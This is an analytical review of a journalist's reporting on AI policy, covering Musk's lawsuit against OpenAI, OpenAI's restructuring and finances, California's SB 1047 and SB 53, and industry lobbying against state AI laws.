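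In *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous blogger with no legal training went through the judge's order and showed that she had not written that. Her "toss-up" was over whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use them only for the nonprofit's purposes. The founders' emails were "highly suggestive" of one, but other evidence implied that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In a footnote she found his standing to sue sufficient for the purposes of the motion. She did write that preventing a breach would be in the public interest, but only "if a trust was indeed created".

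Lovely had mentioned the trust question, but he treated it as part of standing. That made Musk's case look much stronger than it was. If standing had been the only real doubt, a plaintiff with undisputed standing would probably have won. But the judge doubted whether OpenAI had broken any promise, and she rated Musk's chances on that question as roughly even, well below the former employee's 75%. The attorneys general could have relied on OpenAI's founding documents instead of its emails to Musk, but in that case her order was little guide to their chances.

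Lovely's conclusion was more reasonable than his argument for it. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who described the trust question correctly, still thought there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The blogger agreed that going to trial at all was bad news for OpenAI, and admitted that one passage, on the harm done when public money funds a nonprofit's conversion, came close to supporting Lovely. But the blogger made the better forecast, that the attorneys general might settle their concerns with OpenAI out of court.

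The trial began in spring 2026, about six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring. On 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk happened before the cut-off dates, which according to The American Bazaar fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The judge said there was so much evidence for this that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

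The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached Musk's allegations. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, considers appeals on such grounds very rare because the time limit is usually a clear rule. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026. The lawsuit never became the obstacle Lovely expected, but it failed because of timing, which has no bearing on whether the restructuring was lawful.

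### Did the law forbid the restructuring?

In October 2025 Lovely wrote as if his experts' view, that OpenAI had to show the change would advance its mission, were settled law. His best argument came from Michael Dorff, the UCLA expert he had interviewed in March, who said that a charity can change its purpose only when the old one is defunct. The March of Dimes, founded to fight polio, could adopt a new purpose once vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease, but nobody thinks the work of making AI safe and beneficial is finished.

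OpenAI answered that its purpose had not changed. The new company has the same mission, and the nonprofit still appoints its directors. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor who studies venture capital, gave a similar explanation in a CalMatters article that LAist republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. He said the nonprofit structure had made it hard to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. On this view, a charity that can't afford to build AGI won't have much influence over it. That is a serious argument, but OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars under the old structure, so it needed to show that it would soon be unable to raise more.

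The legal test may also be looser than Lovely said. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes a brief in Musk's case in which Delaware's attorney general had described her review. She would ask whether the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets would be "lost or impaired", whether the new company would keep to that purpose, and whether the directors were meeting their duties. She might also have to decide whether the terms were entirely fair. Because these questions are mostly about harm, a restructuring that left the mission no worse off could pass her test but fail Lovely's.

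Lovely presented one side of an open dispute as settled law, relying on legal experts who were mostly critical of OpenAI. Dorff later signed the Not For Private Gain letter, as did the economist Luigi Zingales, whom Lovely also quoted; 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* lists both as signatories. The legal experts may be right about the law. Not For Private Gain still maintained in November 2025 that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the mission. But the attorneys general only agreed not to object while OpenAI met their conditions, and they reserved the right to go to court. That is weaker than a finding that the deal was lawful, and no court has decided the question.

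### Had little changed?

Lovely's October post is inconsistent about the deal. He calls it a "relative win on governance", but writes towards the end that the final plan "largely defaulted" to what OpenAI had wanted all along, and that the company's employees were happy about nonprofit control "despite how little had actually changed".

Not For Private Gain's November statement contains the most careful comparison of the December 2024 proposal with the outcome. Under the proposal, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave grants for health, education and science, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. The outcome is clearly better on six of the statement's eight points. It has better terms on safety decisions, nonprofit control and the size of the nonprofit's stake. The attorneys general also keep some oversight, most of the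 company's directors must be independent, and the company has adopted OpenAI's Charter, including a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and help it instead.

On the seventh point, the nonprofit lost the right to govern AGI itself under both plans. On the eighth, philanthropy, both plans promised grants. Some of the gains are also weaker than they look. For instance, the promise to help a rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the campaign doubts that it is legally binding. Overall, the campaign called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to the mission.

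Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote the statement, explained the choice of baseline in an interview that month. He thought the outcome was a lot better than the December 2024 plan, but "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI was supposed to be when it was founded. Whitmer and his colleagues had campaigned for concessions, so they had some reason to see the ones they got as valuable. But he also pointed out that the safety committee was four part-time volunteers without permanent staff, and wondered whether they would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions.

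Other critics were closer to Lovely's gloomier verdict. Orson Aguilar, from the coalition of California nonprofits, told CalMatters that the company still influenced the nonprofit that supposedly oversaw it, and that nothing meaningful had changed. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people sit on both boards. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. LAist also quotes Bartlett, who expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" on paper but wanted to see who would sit on it.

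Aguilar and Bell worried mainly about who would use the nonprofit's powers, while the campaign's comparison was mainly about which powers it had. Both matter, but the powers are new compared with the December 2024 plan, and the committee's two requests to delay a model suggest that they are more than a formality. Lovely's "how little had actually changed" is fair about the money, since the caps disappear under either plan. His "relative win" is the better judgment on governance. His scepticism made more sense in May, when OpenAI had promised control without saying what that meant and the attorneys general had not yet imposed their twenty conditions.

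### Two other stories about OpenAI

In April 2025 Lovely reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was responsible for catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The basic facts are solid. Candela had announced on LinkedIn that he was now "an intern" on a healthcare team, and OpenAI confirmed the change. A spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and divided the Preparedness work among several teams. The spokesperson also said Candela had been closely involved in a new version of the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI published that version shortly after Lovely asked for comment.

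Lovely saw the move as part of a pattern of safety staff leaving and OpenAI cutting corners. OpenAI had also replaced Candela's predecessor without an announcement, so "quietly" was a fair description. But a reorganisation can strengthen or weaken safety work, and a change of job title doesn't show which happened. The same post included better evidence from Adler, who was "overall happy" to see the new framework but noticed that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned to be better at dangerous tasks.

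Lovely's attack on Zitron, *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, is about whether OpenAI loses money on its customers. Zitron, a blogger and public relations consultant, had long argued that it does, so that growth would only make its losses worse. In June 2026 he published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which someone had leaked to him. Lovely used them to calculate the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service:

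| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The margins are positive and rising, which is strong evidence against Zitron's claim that serving customers alone cost two or three times OpenAI's revenue. According to Lovely, Zitron responded that the cost of training models should count too. Lovely answered that this is a different argument, because a company can spread a fixed cost over more customers as it grows. He also said he had never called OpenAI profitable or its business model sustainable.

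A reader with start-up experience objected, more convincingly, that Lovely had ignored sales and marketing. If all of that spending counts as a cost of getting and keeping customers, the 2025 surplus of $5.57 billion becomes a shortfall of about $160 million. Counting all of it is too strict, since some of the money pays for customers who will stay for years, but it makes Lovely's route to profit through growth look much less certain. The reader also asked where the accounts put the depreciation of AI chips. The published totals don't show this, or where OpenAI books the cost of its hundreds of millions of free users. Lovely therefore goes too far in claiming that the data "definitively" show a large surplus even with those users included.

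OpenAI has kept growing since the post, though unevenly. EconoTimes puts its annualized revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025. But the annualized figure had not risen in two months, and results for the quarter were almost 20% below the company's projections.

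## How did it cover California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and was it right?

Most of Lovely's coverage of SB 1047 appeared in magazines rather than in Obsolete, and he wrote far less about SB 53. He correctly predicted what would happen to SB 1047 and was right about most of the false claims its opponents made. But he accused them of lying about a point that was unclear in the bill's text, and he was too quick to dismiss the governor's reasons for the veto.

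### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and amended it heavily in August 2024. The final version applied to AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered new versions of those models if the additional training, known as fine-tuning, cost more than $10 million. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would have had to:

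- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage;
- keep back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- be able to shut down the models they controlled;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

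The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, a first fine could reach $10 million. But a fine was possible only if the violation had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind. Lovely wrote in his August post that fines would now require "catastrophic harm" or an imminent risk. This overstated the requirement, since the final text mentions any bodily harm or harm to property. He was right, though, that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a developer, since the bill does not make those orders depend on harm.

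### Was Andreessen Horowitz lying?

Lovely made his main case in The Nation on 15 August 2024, in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. He argued that AI executives had warned that their technology might kill everyone and had called for regulation, but fought the first bill that would have regulated them. His harshest criticism was of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which he said had "brazenly lied" about the bill. He repeated the charge in *Lies and deception*, which he wrote with the newsletter Transformer and also published on his Substack.

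Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to a request for comment on that piece, but it had already defended its claims in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Brookings, a Washington think tank, later examined the same four disputes in a commentary, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

Lovely's best example is the claim that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for anything hazardous. The bill at that time required "reasonable assurance", and it stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm quotes that passage in its own letter and objects that the bill doesn't explain what reasonable assurance does mean. That is a fair criticism of vague drafting, but the firm also concedes that the bill did not require proof. The August amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard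 that courts have applied for centuries.

Lovely was also right about the claims that developers could be jailed, although the worst one came from Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, rather than Andreessen Horowitz. Y Combinator organised a letter falsely warning that developers might be imprisoned for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their product. The bill required developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, and perjury in California requires someone to state something they know is untrue. Andreessen Horowitz had said only that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability", which was true until the August amendments removed the perjury penalty. *Lies and deception* calls this misleading because the firm did not mention that only deliberate liars were at risk. That omission made the statement one-sided, but not a lie.

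The firm made a weak argument and a better one about start-ups. It wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings attributes to a misreading of the word "developer". The version it was criticising covered fine-tuning only above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million. In its letter, the firm could name only three existing models that had used that much computing power. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The final text rules that out, since it counts people as developers only if their own training or fine-tuning exceeds the thresholds.

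The firm's better argument was that a new state agency could later change the thresholds and bring in smaller companies. The final bill mostly addressed this by letting the agency change only the threshold for the number of operations, not the $100 million minimum. Lovely asked why a start-up rich enough to train such a model could not afford basic safety tests, and the firm had no good answer.

The charge of lying is weakest on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li said the shutdown requirement would devastate them, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Lovely called this false, relying on Wiener's statement that the bill had never required developers to control copies no longer in their possession. But the bill's June text was ambiguous. It limited the requirement to copies "controlled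 by a developer" but also applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out in its letter, and Wiener's final amendments added the missing words.

Brookings considers the bill's text ambiguous enough that the claim may not have misrepresented it. It adds that the bill could have discouraged open releases for another reason. People can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous one was not reasonable care. Lovely wrote in October that Li had made the claim "falsely", without mentioning the ambiguity. He had a stronger point about her financial interests, since her Fortune article did not disclose that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company.

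Lovely also made a smaller mistake. He dismissed the idea that AI companies would leave California, saying the bill applied to "anybody doing business" there. The bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention doing business in California, and the firm had argued that this omission left the bill open to a constitutional challenge.

### The expectations of August 2024

The day after the Nation article, Lovely wrote in Obsolete that SB 1047 could pass easily and still not become law, and that industry was "clearly" counting on a veto. He noted that the legislature had not overridden one since 1979. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

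He also wrote that he did not expect any major AI company besides Anthropic to support the bill. This was wrong, or nearly so. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it, and Astral Codex Ten counts xAI among the big companies that did. Anthropic itself was lukewarm, saying only that the bill was good on balance, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters. The mistake does little to weaken Lovely's larger claim, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill.

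Lovely's forecast about federal regulation has held up best. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had just asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Lovely concluded that "meaningful federal AI safety regulations" would not come soon from either party. More than two years later, Congress had not passed binding safety rules for the developers of the largest models.

### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

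Lovely argued that Newsom vetoed the bill because the industry had lobbied him with the help of national Democrats. He first made this argument in Jacobin, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, and developed it in the Guardian on 16 October 2024, in *Californians Want Controls on AI*. He thought the "death knell" was probably a statement against the bill by Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. She cited Li's article and the letter from the eight members of Congress, which an Andreessen Horowitz partner had been the first to publish.

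The Guardian article supports this by citing political donations and stock holdings. The first three signatories of the letter had together received more than $4 million from the industry, nearly $1 million of it through Google. Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of four technology companies. These are real conflicts of interest, but they are weaker evidence than Lovely implies. Such donation totals usually include gifts from a company's employees, many of whom live in or near these members' districts. Lovely also repeated speculation, without direct evidence, that Pelosi wanted to hurt Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat.

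Supporters of the bill gave Scott Alexander a slightly different account, in which Andreessen Horowitz was loud but perhaps not the most influential opponent. They pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, had given $200,000 to that campaign, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. These sources were anonymous and had just lost the fight over the bill, and neither they nor Lovely could show what opponents said to Newsom. But both accounts make it plausible that people Newsom owed favours had his attention.

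Newsom gave other reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large one would face strict rules even for basic tasks, while a small one making important decisions would face none.

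Lovely replied only to the first objection, asking whether Newsom meant that California should regulate neither large nor small models because both could be risky. The joke is good but doesn't fully answer the objection, because many of the bill's critics wanted to regulate harmful uses rather than the making of models. Eight organisations, including the trade group NetChoice (2024), argued for this in a letter to Newsom. Alexander's reply was better. He argued that terrorists who adapt a model to make a weapon won't obey rules about its use, so the state can usefully regulate only the company that built it.

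The opponents' letter also called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" and doubted that anyone could calculate the "average market price" of computing power. The objection about price was minor, since the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate. The objection about harms was central to the dispute, because if catastrophic misuse was unlikely, audits and legal uncertainty would burden developers for little benefit. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, present this as an honest disagreement about how likely and how near the dangers were. They also note that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. This existing duty makes the opponents' predictions of ruin less credible, but it also means that Lovely overstated the bill's effect when he wrote that it "would have established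 liability" for catastrophes.

Newsom's later conduct is the best evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also singles out the developers of the largest models, so he can't have considered that approach unacceptable in itself. The difference was that SB 53 demanded less of those companies.

### SB 53

Obsolete's section listings include no post devoted to SB 53, which passed in September 2025, while Lovely was finishing his book and tracking OpenAI's restructuring. Readers who relied on the newsletter to follow California's AI laws would have learned about SB 1047, which failed, in detail, but very little about SB 53.

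| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

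The new law applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that their plans must cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they cause harm.

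The whistleblower protections also shrank. SB 1047 would have protected any employee of a covered developer who told the state about a serious danger, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on safety. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute if they report that the company has broken the law, but not if they report a serious danger that doesn't break any law.

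SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main achievement is to make voluntary safety policies enforceable. The large AI companies had already published such policies but could change or ignore them without penalty. Now the attorney general can fine a company that does not follow its own policy. But each company still writes its own policy, and a vague one is easier to follow.

The much milder opposition to SB 53 fits one of Lovely's explanations well. He wrote in August 2024 that companies fought SB 1047 because "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability", and SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care and the damages that came with it. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) overstates the industry's support in its title. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described continued industry lobbying against what it called a "watered-down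 bill". After Newsom signed it, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz complained in Lima-Strong's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* that it still regulated how companies develop AI.

SB 53 is harder to reconcile with Lovely's more pessimistic view of the veto. Newsom had promised to work on a replacement, and he appointed a group of experts whose recommendations became the basis of SB 53. Li, whom Lovely had criticised for her role in defeating SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Industry influence seems to have determined how strict California's law would be, but it did not stop the state from passing one.

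### The attempt to ban state AI laws

While SB 53 was moving through the legislature, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* describes how a House committee passed a ten-year ban on enforcement in May 2025 and a Senate version in June tied the ban to federal broadband money. Lovely reported on the proposal in Obsolete that June. He also had an exchange about conflicting state laws with Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank.

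Chilson worries that one state's rules affect everyone. In Nicastro's *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (2025), he compared state laws to laboratory experiments and said that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". He has a point about laws like SB 53, because a developer is unlikely to have one safety plan for California and another for Texas. But a company can obey two different laws by following the stricter one, unless obeying one means breaking the other. Hung (2026) notes that the ban would have barred state AI laws entirely, including those that didn't contradict any other rule.

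The proposed ban also supports a warning Lovely gave a year earlier. Technology lobbyists argued against SB 1047 by saying they preferred a federal law, and he wrote that the industry's allies in Congress would block one. The 2025 proposal would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules.

Supporters renamed the ban a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years and added exceptions, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Industry still lost. Neenan (2025) reported in *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

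Supporters of preemption tried again that November and failed again. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

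The industry also turned to elections. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Safety advocates have their own groups, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them, Public First Action. Lovely's picture of industry against civil society has become less accurate because a leading AI company now funds much of the opposition.

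In September 2026, Obsolete argued that OpenAI was using Leading the Future to fight regulation while denying responsibility for it. Lovely mostly drew on other journalists' work. Brockman and his wife had given the group $25 million, and he told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, had "helped set up" the group. One Washington policy strategist said congressional staff treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's.

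OpenAI denies the connection. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, it said it had not donated to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and had no "visibility into their operations". It also said Brockman's support was personal. A spokesperson had previously told WIRED that OpenAI had given no money or other support to Leading the Future or its sister nonprofit, Build American AI.

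The most direct evidence against that denial is in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which quotes one of the group's operatives calling OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". Lovely identifies the operative as Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI. Leamer was in a position to know, but OpenAI repeated its denial, and no payment from the company has become public. Lehane says he currently plays no part in the group's decisions and has given it no feedback since its launch.

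Lovely makes a good case that OpenAI's leaders helped create and pay for Leading the Future and could probably influence it, but he does not show that the company directs it. His conclusion that they want to "kill regulations using any means necessary" goes even further beyond his evidence. The post describes sister groups hiring influencers and running fake accounts, but gives no evidence that anyone at OpenAI ordered or approved those tactics.
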